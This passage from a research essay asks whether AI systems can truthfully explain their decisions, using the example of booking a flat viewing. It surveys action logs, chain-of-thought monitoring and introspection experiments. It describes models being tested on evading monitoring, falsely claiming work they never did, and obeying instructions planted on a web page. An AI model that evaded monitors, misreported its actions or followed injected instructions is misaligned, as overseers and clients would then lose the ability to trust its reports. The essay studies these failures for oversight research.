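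Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. None of this shows that Astra would misreport why it chose a flat. But as models gain control over what they write while working, the chain of thought becomes more like the explanation a client gets afterwards, so there is less reason to trust it over that explanation. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of examining a model that don't rely on the chain of thought. Some experts quoted by Fortune (2026) fear that other companies will go further and build models that reason without readable text, which would make such methods more necessary.

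### What an action log proves

The action log doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write about itself. It is most useful for requests that take many steps, such as finding ten flats, emailing the agents and arranging a day of viewings. Even the short request about two flats might leave a log like this invented one:

| Log entry | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 Map search for Mill Lane: one result | The system received a map of the street | Whether the map affected the choice |
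| 10:03 Map search for Station Road: timed out | The system received no map of the street | Whether the model took the gap into account |
| 10:07 Booking request, Mill Lane, Thursday 18:00: "confirmed" | The letting agent's software accepted the booking | Why the system chose Mill Lane |

If the model tells the client "I looked up both streets", the second entry shows that this is false. A language model can make such a claim, unlike SHRDLU, which explained itself from its own record. The claim is also plausible, because a reader would expect a competent assistant to have searched a map. When ChatGPT assured the New York lawyers that the invented cases were in legal databases, a log would have shown whether it had searched any.

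To measure how often a model reports work it never did, a developer could list every action the model claims in its reports and count those with no matching entry in the log. The disclosure rates from the hint experiments concern a different failure, leaving out influences, and a model might be prone to one failure but not the other.

Claims can be checked against the log only when they concern actions that pass through other software. The claim "I compared the rents" can't be checked this way, because the comparison happens inside the model and leaves no entry. "I read the whole listing" can be checked only in part, because the log can show that the text reached the model but not what the model did with it. A missing entry proves that an action didn't happen only if the software records every action and the model can't alter the record. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI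 Safety and Beneficence Research*, a 2017 survey of research topics, therefore recommends protected logs, which it compares to an aircraft's black box.

The log can't supply the reason for an action, but the chain of thought sometimes can. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The log would show only a transfer to a particular account, which the user might have requested. The sentence reveals that the model obeyed an instruction somebody had planted on a web page. When OpenAI monitors Astra inside the company, it checks everything the model does along with its chain of thought. If the two records conflict about what happened, the log is the better evidence.

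### Where summaries fail

A client is unlikely to read a log of several thousand entries to find out how a system arranged some viewings. According to the Future of Life Institute's survey, a useful audit trail needs ways to prioritise, filter and summarise its entries, which were research problems in 2017. A language model can now summarise a log in seconds, but the client then has to trust that the summary is accurate.

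Researchers who study the chain of thought also have too much text to read themselves, and their use of automatic readers gives some idea of how far to trust one. METR's researchers had a language model search thousands of runs for unfaithful ones, and where the clue was hard, they checked the flagged runs by hand. They would have missed any unfaithful runs that the model failed to flag. Zaman and Srivastava's automatic judge agreed with their own readings 80% of the time. *Lie to Me* reports an average disclosure rate of 69.7% under one way of judging the text and 82.6% under another. For the model OLMo-3-7B-Think, the two figures were 56.9% and 80.2%. These judges only had to detect whether a text acknowledged a known hint. A summariser has a harder task because it must pick out what matters without being told what to look for.

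A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the system sends the booking request three times because the first two attempts time out. "I booked a viewing at Mill Lane" is accurate, but the agent's software may have accepted all three requests, leaving the client with three appointments. The summariser left out the first two attempts because they seemed irrelevant. If the model that did the work also writes the summary, it may repeat its mistake of assuming that those attempts failed.

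One partial remedy is to link each sentence of the summary to the log entries behind it. The client can then check that a successful search supports the sentence "I looked up both streets." Links don't show what the summary leaves out, so it also helps if separate software lists every error, every repeated command and every action that can't be undone, whether or not the model rates them as important.

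### How much should a report contain?

The Future of Life Institute's survey calls this the problem of report sufficiency, which is how to give a person enough information without overwhelming them. It suggests that a report on a decision might be sufficient if it gives the main factors and what would have changed the decision. For the flats, that could be "I chose Mill Lane because it's quieter, and without the railway I'd have picked Station Road." Doshi-Velez and colleagues centred their legal standard on similar questions in the same year.

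The right amount of detail varies with the use, so the survey doesn't propose a fixed length. It suggests that a system should record and report more when the risk or uncertainty is higher. Two or three sentences are enough for a viewing the client can cancel. If the client has authorised the system to sign a lease, the report should include the notice period, the deposit, anything the system couldn't verify, and how close the choice was.

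A conversation makes it easier to judge how much detail to give, since the client can start with a short report and ask for more. The survey adds that the system must have logged the details in depth. This condition matters more now than it did in 2017, because a language model without a log can still answer "What time did you contact the agent?" and sound just as certain. OpenAI also found that asking a model follow-up questions and reading the chain of thought behind its answers made the model easier to monitor.

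Letting the system decide when to say more has a drawback that the survey doesn't discuss. The system can give more detail only about risks and doubts that it recognises. If it took "better" to mean "cheaper" without noticing any ambiguity, it would treat the request as routine and send a short report. The client needs to know how the system interpreted the request even when it has found no ambiguity.

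## Can a language model observe its own internal states?

A system can name an influence on its choice only if it can detect that influence. A model might, for example, favour whichever listing comes first in the message. Evidence of how this habit affected the booking may exist only in the activations, not in the action log or the chain of thought. To answer "Why Mill Lane?" truthfully, the model would have to extract that information from its activations and put it into words.

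Researchers call this introspection, though they disagree about what else the word requires. Attention gives a model some access to its earlier activations, as the rhyming couplet showed, but using an activation to finish a rhyme is different from reporting on it. A correct report may also be just a good guess, so researchers look for privileged access, which is self-knowledge that no outside observer could have.

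### Predicting its own behaviour

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access by comparing a model's predictions of its own replies with another model's predictions of them. They fine-tuned the first model on facts about its own behaviour, then described a new prompt and asked it to predict some property of its reply. For the flats, the question might be "If someone sent you these two listings, would you pick the first?" The researchers could check the prediction by sending the model the actual prompt. They also fine-tuned the second model on the same facts and asked it to predict the first model's replies. If the predictions depended only on those facts, the second model should have done equally well, but the first model predicted its own replies more accurately.

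This comparison is stricter than the one by Mayne and colleagues, who swapped explanations between models, because here the outsider was trying to describe the right model. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but disappeared on more complex ones and on questions unlike those in training.

The model may also have predicted its own behavior without observing its internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, as Binder and colleagues did, that it could have worked out what it would say to the prompt and then reported on that. A model that can do this might correctly answer "Would you have picked Station Road without the railway?", one of the questions courts want decision-makers to answer. But it would be making the choice again, and would learn nothing about how it made the original one.

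Other early evidence was negative. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) reports this failure in tests of 21 open models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests often don't distinguish real self-knowledge from general knowledge of the world, or from a model simulating itself in text.

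### Putting a concept into a running model

A more direct test is to change a model's activations and see whether the model reports the change. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) using concept injection, which adds the activation pattern of a known concept to a running model.

To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before it replied. He did the same for many other words and subtracted their average, which removed whatever the prompts had in common. He then added the result to the model's activations at one layer while it was doing something else:

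$$h' = h + \alpha\,(a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a})$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at that layer, $a_{\text{bread}}$ is the recording for "bread", $\bar{a}$ is the average for the other words, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection.

Before each trial, the researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some trials. They then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model replied. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the injected concept, and then name it correctly.

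The order matters because a strong injection makes a model talk about bread whether or not it detects the injection. Completing "I am thinking about" with "bread" therefore does not show that the model detected anything. It is better evidence if the model first answers yes to the question about injection, because nothing it has written by then could have revealed the injection.

Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* quotes a successful reply from Claude Opus 4.1. When Lindsey injected the concept "betrayal", the model replied that it was experiencing "something that feels like an intrusive thought", named the concept, and added that nothing in the conversation would have led to it. Lindsey warns that the experiment supports only the detection and the name. The description of how the thought felt may be confabulation.

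With 50 randomly chosen words, Opus 4.1 succeeded on only about 20% of trials, even with the injection at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Claude Opus 4 did about as well, and Anthropic's other models did worse. The test worked best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "peace". Patterns of random numbers were much harder to detect, and led to a report on only 9 of 100 trials even at a greater strength.

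Lindsey ran several checks for false alarms. Anthropic's publicly released models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. He also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no, and it did not start answering yes. The model might also have claimed to detect something just so it could talk about the injected concept, so he tried a prompt that invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded on 18% of trials.

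The prompt began by explaining how introspection works, which seems to have helped a great deal. A client who asks why the system chose Mill Lane won't give it that explanation. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

### A word the model did not choose

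Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the client's question because he asked the model about something it had apparently just done. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Models usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

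The models could have worked this out from the text, since "bread" was an odd response to the sentence. To test whether the activations also mattered, Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" before the forced reply. The model then claimed more often that it had meant the word. Injecting the pattern afterwards, during the question, did not have the same effect. The answer therefore depended partly on what the model had been computing before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1.

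This is good evidence that a model can use its earlier activations to judge whether it intended an action. It is much weaker evidence that a model can explain its reasons. When the injection led the model to accept "bread" as its own choice, it readily made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind, though it had not chosen the word. Most people in the choice blindness experiment also readily explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually rejected.

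### Detecting a disturbance without naming it

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, examined the two abilities separately. They ran the test on two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with Lindsey's 50 words and 771 more. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials and Llama in up to 31.7%. The models named the right concept much less often, in at most 13.9% of trials for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. In trials without an injection, 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama, neither model reported one.

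Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had been reading the injected concept imperfectly, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "rockets" for "satellites". Instead, both models tended to guess common, concrete, pleasant words whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models could detect that something was unusual without reliable access to what it was.

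They tested this idea by trying to change one ability without the other. In the original prompt, the model appears to acknowledge the instructions with "Ok". When the researchers replaced "Ok" with the concept they were about to inject, Qwen became much better at naming it. At one layer, its success rate rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection improved less, by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer.

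In another experiment, the injection stopped before Qwen began its reply. Qwen reported an injection about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the later layers. Correct guesses also appeared later in the reply than wrong ones, up to about 43 words in for one layer, compared with about 12 for wrong guesses. Most likely, Qwen detected the disturbance early, and the continuing injection then sometimes pushed its wording towards the right concept.

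Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible guesses. In the example of the flats, a system would fail in an equivalent way if it correctly reported that something odd had affected its choice, but wrongly named the rent as the cause because rent is a common reason for choosing a flat.

The detection result is less secure than it appears from the figures, because at many layers Qwen was just as likely to answer yes when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether *another* model had received an injection. They therefore concentrated on layers where this didn't happen. Even at one of those layers, the injection made Qwen claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported its own injections more often than it made either of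 these claims, so the researchers think some of the detection is real.

Results also depend on how strictly researchers score them. A forum post titled *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes by Lindsey's criterion on one of the models Lederman and Mahowald used. Lederman and Mahowald tried far more words, left out incoherent replies, and admit that their automatic grader sometimes accepted names too readily. These differences may explain part of the disagreement. The post's preferred explanation is that Anthropic's training gives Claude an ability Llama lacks.

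In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs that models can recover more of the content than this. They injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a smaller Qwen model. The model generated replies denying any injection, but its middle layers contained clear signals of one, which faded in the last few layers. Adding accurate information to the prompt about how a model might introspect raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

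With nine possible concepts, the model's guesses carried 1.05 bits of information about which one the researchers had injected, up from 0.61 without the extra information. Identifying nine equally likely concepts perfectly would take about 3.2 bits, so the model recovered some information about the concept, but far from all of it. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection can make a word more likely to appear even if the model hasn't recognised it. The experiment doesn't clearly distinguish this effect from recognition, so it weakens their conclusion but doesn't overturn it.

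### Is detecting something odd the same as introspection?

Singh and colleagues argue that most of this evidence doesn't demonstrate introspection, even if the models' reports are accurate. They say introspection requires privileged access, so a task doesn't count if a model could do it from the input alone. It also requires second-order computation, which means the report must come from a representation of the model's internal state, such as "my normal processing has been altered", and not just from the state itself.

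A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large would detect many injections, but few people would call it introspection. When a model labels a film review as positive, it uses its activations, as it does for everything, but this doesn't mean it is observing them. Lindsey had included a similar requirement in his definition of introspection, and acknowledged that he hadn't directly shown that the models met it.

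One experimental design that Singh and colleagues re-examined came from Li Ji-An and others, who measured how strongly a pattern appeared in a model's activations as it read short sentences about right and wrong behaviour. Li Ji-An's team sorted the sentences into two groups by that strength, showed the model some sentences with their groups, and asked it to sort new ones. The model did better than chance, which seemed to show that it knew something about its own activations.

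But anyone can tell a sentence about being cruel to a baby from one about being kind by reading it. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the numbers representing the input words, before the model had processed them, and these classifiers did as well as the model or better. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a pattern that no longer corresponded to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common group. Similarly, a model that reports "the railway was active in my processing" may only have read the word "railway" in the listing.

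Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is the same with or without an injection. But Singh and colleagues objected that in Lindsey's trials, "somebody altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" were always true together, so a yes from the model could have meant either. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This made the conversation strange without directly altering the activations.

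Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's result on the original test. Taken at face value, Llama's results would make it much better at introspection than Claude. But both models frequently reported an injection when the researchers had only added the strange instruction. When the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result but failed when it had three options.

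This is a serious problem for claims that these models specifically detect interference with their activations. It applies less directly to Claude, which Singh and colleagues couldn't test because Anthropic does not give outsiders access to its activations. In a related check, Lindsey had injected a word while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the Claude models did both much better than chance. They could therefore keep an injected concept separate from the text, although this is easier than working out where a disturbance came from.

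Singh and colleagues, who don't claim that language models are incapable of introspection, want researchers to look for its mechanism inside the model, where every activation can be inspected. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does part of this work. It identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an intervention, and others that affect where it says the intervention happened. If these results hold up, the reports depend on particular parts of the model. It is harder to determine whether those parts represent the model's own state or work like the simple rule about unusually large activations.

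If a system always gave the true cause of its choice, a client might not care whether the report came from second-order computation. The practical problem is that an alarm for anything unusual can be accurate without giving any information about the cause.

### Training a model to find the disturbance

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, asked whether training could give small models an ability they lacked. They first showed that yes-or-no questions are not a reliable test for such models. Injecting a concept into the eight-billion-parameter Llama made it more likely to answer yes when asked about an injected thought, but equally so when asked whether the Moon is made of green cheese.

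A task from *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no question. The model reads ten numbered sentences while researchers inject a concept into one of them, and it has to give that sentence's number, so a general tendency to say yes can't help. The researchers move the injection through all ten positions without changing the text, so the model can't infer the answer from the wording either.

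They ran this task many times and fine-tuned each model to produce the right number. They then averaged each model's accuracy over a range of layers and injection strengths. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Size of Llama model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| 3 billion | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8 billion | 16.8% | 28.3% |

The averages obscure differences between the models. The two larger models could already locate every injection at the best layer and strength before any training. The smallest model couldn't, but it improved greatly with training. Training with random numbers in place of real concepts raised its accuracy to only 14.9%. The ability to locate a disturbance depends on training as well as on a model's size.

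Hahami and colleagues also claim that the training taught a more general skill. They gave the models two sentences with injections of different strengths and asked which injection was stronger, a task that wasn't part of the training. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing, though it reached 100% at its best setting. This is weak evidence of a general ability to read activations, and Singh and colleagues had already warned that fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for one particular task.

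Even a model that performed this task perfectly would be far from able to explain how it handled a request. It only has to produce a number from one to ten, not identify the injected concept or explain how the injection affected anything else. Training a model to explain its decisions is a different task, which involves giving it examples of what influenced them.

### What a year of replications found

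In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed the first year of research on concept injection and repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models. He tested how much other explanations could account for without assuming introspection. He also examined the opposite problem, that models may deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves, regardless of what they can detect.

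Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". He concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection, and that they generally undermine the case for it. He doesn't think the question is settled, partly because the most plausible candidates are models that only their developers can examine in this way. But he argues that because open models can produce similar results for other reasons, the companies' researchers now have to show that their models are different.

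That seems a fair place to put the burden of proof. The best evidence for introspection comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models, which outsiders can't repeat. Experiments open to outsiders have found a bias towards answering yes, frequent guesses of "apple", and confusion between strange activations and strange text. Lindsey's controls address the bias towards yes in Claude, and the results of his forced-word experiment are hard to explain from the text alone. It is reasonable to believe that some models have a little access to their own states, but not to assume that a model is using that access in any particular explanation.

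### From an injected concept to a reason for choosing a flat

The booking lacks the features that made these experiments work. Lindsey warned the models that an injection might occur, and the injected concept had nothing to do with the conversation. "Betrayal" stands out when nobody has mentioned it, but a pattern for "railway" would not stand out while a model is reading that Station Road backs on to a railway.

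A habit of choosing the first listing would be harder still to detect, because it would be part of the model's normal processing rather than a disturbance to it. A model that could detect every injected concept might still find nothing unusual to report, like the shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right. It might then explain that it chose Mill Lane because it's quieter.

The client also needs to know which concept decided the choice, not just which concepts were active. The model would probably represent the railway, the rent and the client's working habits whenever it read the listings, whichever flat it chose. It could truthfully report all three and still be wrong about which one was decisive. To be right, it would need evidence that removing the railway would have changed the choice and that lowering the rent would not.

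Researchers could test for that knowledge by strengthening or weakening the pattern for the railway while the model chooses, then checking whether its explanation changes when its choice does. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" comes closest to this test. Lindsey altered the model's apparent intention and then asked the model about it. The model's claim about its intention changed with its activations, but the reason it gave was made up.

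## Can a model be trained to explain itself truthfully?

Developers reward language models for describing the world accurately, but seldom for describing themselves accurately. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) suggests that this is one reason the models' explanations are so often unfaithful. Several research groups have tried to train models to describe themselves accurately.

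Most attempts use the same method. Researchers measure what influences a model's behaviour, for instance by deleting the railway from Station Road's listing and running the request again. If the model switches to Station Road, they record the correct explanation, that the original choice depended on the railway. After doing this for thousands of requests, they fine-tune the model to give the correct explanations, then test it on requests it wasn't trained on.

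Those tests are needed because a model could do well on familiar requests without learning anything about itself. If the railway was the deciding factor in most of the training examples, the model might just learn to mention railways. It might also learn an accurate description of its own habits, as a colleague could after watching it choose a hundred flats. This would make its explanations more useful, but they would be wrong whenever the model departed from those habits.

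### Reporting hidden weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues gave models a task much like choosing between the two flats. One of the researchers, Adam Morris, also led the study of people choosing between imaginary homes.

The researchers invented 100 choosers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth always chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height for flats. Each chooser had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth might prefer a small flat with low ceilings. The chooser then picked the option with the higher weighted sum.

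Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on 50 choices by each chooser. The examples included the options and the choice, but never the weights. The models learned the preferences well, and the weights that the researchers fitted to the models' new choices correlated with the original weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making one of these choices and report how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

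The researchers then fine-tuned the models to explain themselves, training them on correct reports for half of the choosers and testing them on the other half. They repeated this with the halves swapped. They also tested the models on 100 new choosers, whose preferences the models had to imagine. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights that fitted their choices.

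| Preferences | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | GPT-4o mini before | GPT-4o mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught by fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The model's own | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

After training, the models were nearly as accurate as people had been about the imaginary homes.

Common sense can't explain the results for the taught preferences, because the weights were random. When the original models, before fine-tuning, reported weights for the same choices, their reports correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the fine-tuned models used. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because the researchers never asked for choices and weights in the same conversation.

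The results for the models' own preferences are less secure. A model deciding which cereal Jean Valjean would buy can use its general beliefs about him, and can use the same beliefs to report what he cares about. An outsider with similar beliefs might do almost as well.

Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning a model to choose as Macbeth does may also have made it more likely to state Macbeth's weights, even if the model doesn't examine anything when asked.

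The same doubt applies to *Tell me about yourself* (2025), an earlier experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour that showed a broad tendency, such as seeking or avoiding risk. The models could then describe the tendency with some accuracy, though the examples never named it. A model could get a general description such as "risk-averse" right by luck, so Macbeth's five weights are a much more demanding test.

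Like the people in the study of imaginary homes, the models in both experiments described a standing preference and didn't explain any single choice.

### Explaining what happens inside the model

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) also trained models to answer questions about their own activations. They used three kinds of question and took the correct answers from experiments and existing research tools. To test whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself, they trained other models to answer the same questions about it.

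| Question about the model | Where the correct answer came from | Score when explaining itself | Score of a different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of text activates this pattern? | Descriptions written by automated tools that examine where the pattern is active | 76 | 70 |
| How would the output change if some activations came from another sentence? | Swapping the activations and running the model | 64 | 54 |
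| How would the answer change without the hint? | Deleting the hint and running the model | 83 | 58 |

For the question about patterns, the model was Llama-3.1-8B and the outsider was Qwen3-8B. A pattern that was active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might have the description "city names". Another language model scored how well each answer matched the existing description, out of 100. For the other two questions, Qwen was the model and Llama was the outsider, and the scores are percentages of exactly correct answers. In a typical activation swap, Qwen read "Paris is the capital of" with some activations taken from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer had to predict whether Qwen would still answer "France".

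Qwen was much less accurate before training, when it gave exactly correct answers to only 5% of the questions about swapped activations and 9% of those about hints. It almost never predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen questions so that this happened about half the time. The trained model could not have reached 83% on the hint questions just by learning to sound convincing, because it had to predict which answers would change and what the new ones would be.

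The gap between Qwen and Llama is evidence of privileged access, but other models in this experiment sometimes explained a model as well as it explained itself. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77 when describing its patterns, about the same as the model itself. A much larger relative with 70 billion parameters scored only 64, which rose to 74 when the researchers first trained a component to translate between the two models' activations. Li and colleagues conclude that an explainer does better when its activations resemble those of the model it is explaining. If so, the similarity between the two matters more than whether they are the same model.

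Li and colleagues kept the original model fixed and fine-tuned a copy to explain it. Because fine-tuning can change how the copy behaves, the copy was, strictly speaking, explaining the original model rather than itself. The researchers accept this because they think explaining an existing model is more useful than insisting on strict self-explanation. The client, however, would be dealing with a single system that both chooses the flat and explains the choice.

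### When training changes the behaviour being explained

Suppose the client's request mentions that a property expert recommends Station Road, and the model chooses Station Road. Researchers find that it would choose Mill Lane without the recommendation, so they train it to output the explanation that removing the recommendation would change its choice. But the training also makes the model less influenced by recommendations, so it now chooses Mill Lane with or without this one, and the explanation it learned is no longer true.

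Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that models in this position often explain their new behaviour correctly, even though every explanation in their training data describes the old behaviour. The effect depends on a second goal in the training. Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, which in this case had two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error in explanations} + \lambda \times \text{change in behaviour}$$

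The second part penalises the model for answering ordinary questions differently from the original model, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, Qwen3-8B's behaviour still changed, but less than without the penalty.

The researchers tested it on multiple-choice questions with hints, on moral judgements about stories from Reddit, and on decisions to refuse a request. They looked at cases where the explanation that fitted the old behaviour no longer fitted the new. In these cases, the model's explanations favoured its new behaviour 79% of the time for the hints, 82% for the stories and 63% for the refusals.

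Guo and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain its answer by reusing the computation that produced it. To test this, they moved activations between pairs of prompts that contained the same hint but led to different behaviour. Changes that affected the answer usually affected the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that the training taught more than convincing wording, because a memorised explanation would not be expected to change along with the answer.

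In another test, the researchers taught the model answers to multiple-choice questions made of nonsense words, but gave it no explanations for them. For 90.5% of these questions, it still correctly predicted how removing a hint would change its answer. A version that hadn't learned the nonsense answers could only guess what the first model would do.

The model may just be working out what it would answer without the hint, as Binder and colleagues' models may have done when they predicted their own replies. That would be enough to tell the client what would have happened without the expert's recommendation, but only if the client knew to ask about the expert.

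Without the penalty, the effect reversed, and the model explained its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. The researchers also replaced some correct training explanations with random alternatives and updated the rest to match the model's current behaviour. The model learned to explain itself when at least 70% of the explanations were correct, but its accuracy collapsed at 60% or below.

That threshold may not apply to every kind of error. The researchers also trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which matched explanations of Qwen's own behaviour only 53% of the time. Qwen still explained itself better than it explained Llama, but its accuracy about itself was 69%, compared with 88% when it was trained on explanations of its own behaviour. The explanations of Llama's behaviour follow a consistent pattern, so they may do less harm than random ones. Guo and colleagues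 also report that changing the learning rate, which controls how much each example alters the model, gave results that count against their view of when the effect occurs. The effect seems real, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will occur.

### Causes that nobody planted

Most experiments on self-explanation use planted hints because researchers need to know the right explanation before they can teach it. Random edits to an ordinary request rarely help. Either the answer stays the same, or it changes in an obvious way, as when someone replaces "France" with "Germany" in a question about capital cities. A hint gives researchers one known cause and one behaviour to check. But when the client asks "Why Mill Lane?", the cause could be almost anything in the request or the listings.

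*Would this change your answer?* (2026), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, describes a way to find the causes of a model's behaviour on ordinary requests. The researchers collect 30 replies from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies and flags unexpected behaviour. An automated investigator then runs five to 15 experiments, changing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.

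One investigator studied why Google's model Gemma kept misreading the range of numbers that a simple piece of code could produce. The code used the names "max" and "min" misleadingly, and when the investigator changed them to "a" and "b", the mistake nearly disappeared. Few researchers would have thought to plant that cause, and a reader might not guess it from the conversation.

In September 2026, the team reported using these investigations to train Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. In one kind of training, they described a change to the prompt and asked the model whether it would alter the behaviour. Both models improved, even on questions about planted hints, which the training had not covered. This is a stronger test than most earlier work, in which researchers trained and tested models on similar tasks.

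In the other kind of training, which was closer to what a client wants, the researchers asked the model to explain its behaviour in its own words and to propose experiments that would check the explanation. This training carried over to planted hints only for the larger model, whose score for recognising when a hint had influenced its answer rose from 0.59 to 0.68. The researchers also tested whether the explanations helped observers predict the model's behaviour, a measure called simulatability. The explanations helped weaker observers but made stronger observers less accurate than when they read only the conversation.

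Answering a question about a given cause is much easier than finding the cause. If the client asks whether the railway affected the choice, the model has to consider only the railway. To answer "why?", it must first pick the railway out of everything that might have mattered, and its explanation will omit any influence it doesn't consider.

The team also found no sign of privileged access. Llama, trained on data about Qwen's behaviour, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well without this training, by reading the conversations. The trained models had probably learned an accurate theory of how a model like Qwen behaves, which any capable observer could form.

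This conflicts with the large gap that Li and colleagues found using planted hints and the same two model families. Binder and colleagues had also found no advantage for self-prediction with hints. Karvonen's team can't explain the difference. Until someone can, a high score for explaining a model's behaviour shouldn't count as evidence that the model has observed its own workings.

### Does training in one style of explanation help with another?

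A client may want a different style of explanation from the one a model learned to give. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) tests whether training in one simple style helps with others. The study used two older models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, to sort short texts into categories such as positive and negative.

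Suppose the model labels "I hate waking up early" as negative. It could explain this by naming the most important word, "hate", by copying the sentence with that word blanked out, or by changing the sentence to "I love waking up early" to reverse the label. To create the training explanations, the researchers scored each word's importance by blanking it out, and used the word with the highest score. They judged the model's own explanations by editing the text accordingly and checking whether the label changed.

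For the larger model's judgements of positive and negative texts, the share of explanations that passed this test rose in all three styles:

| Style of explanation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the word | 14% | 26% |
| Blanking out the word | 11% | 20% |
| Rewriting the text | 30% | 60% |

A model trained only to name important words also got better at blanking them out and at rewriting sentences. Doi and colleagues point out that these tasks require very different outputs, so the model can't have learned only a fixed way of wording its answers. The words it chose also varied sensibly with the subject, with "hate" and "love" common for feelings and "Iraq" and "Google" for news topics.

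These results are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they might seem. All three styles depend on finding the same influential word, and most readers would pick "hate" without knowing anything about the model. Training didn't help with every task, and only the ability to name words transferred consistently to new tasks, with gains of about seven and four percentage points in one case. The low scores are partly due to the one-word limit, since even the word the researchers had identified by measurement changed the larger model's label only about 30% of the time.

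### Reporting a hidden habit

If a system always chooses the cheaper flat, the client would want to know. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report such habits. They made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as always buying the cheapest home or playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to an existing model, to make each version describe its own habit.

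This design guards against the simplest kind of imitation. When the researchers asked general questions about a version's behaviour, the same adapter had to give a different description for each version, so it had to draw on something in the version it was attached to. The researchers also trained the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones.

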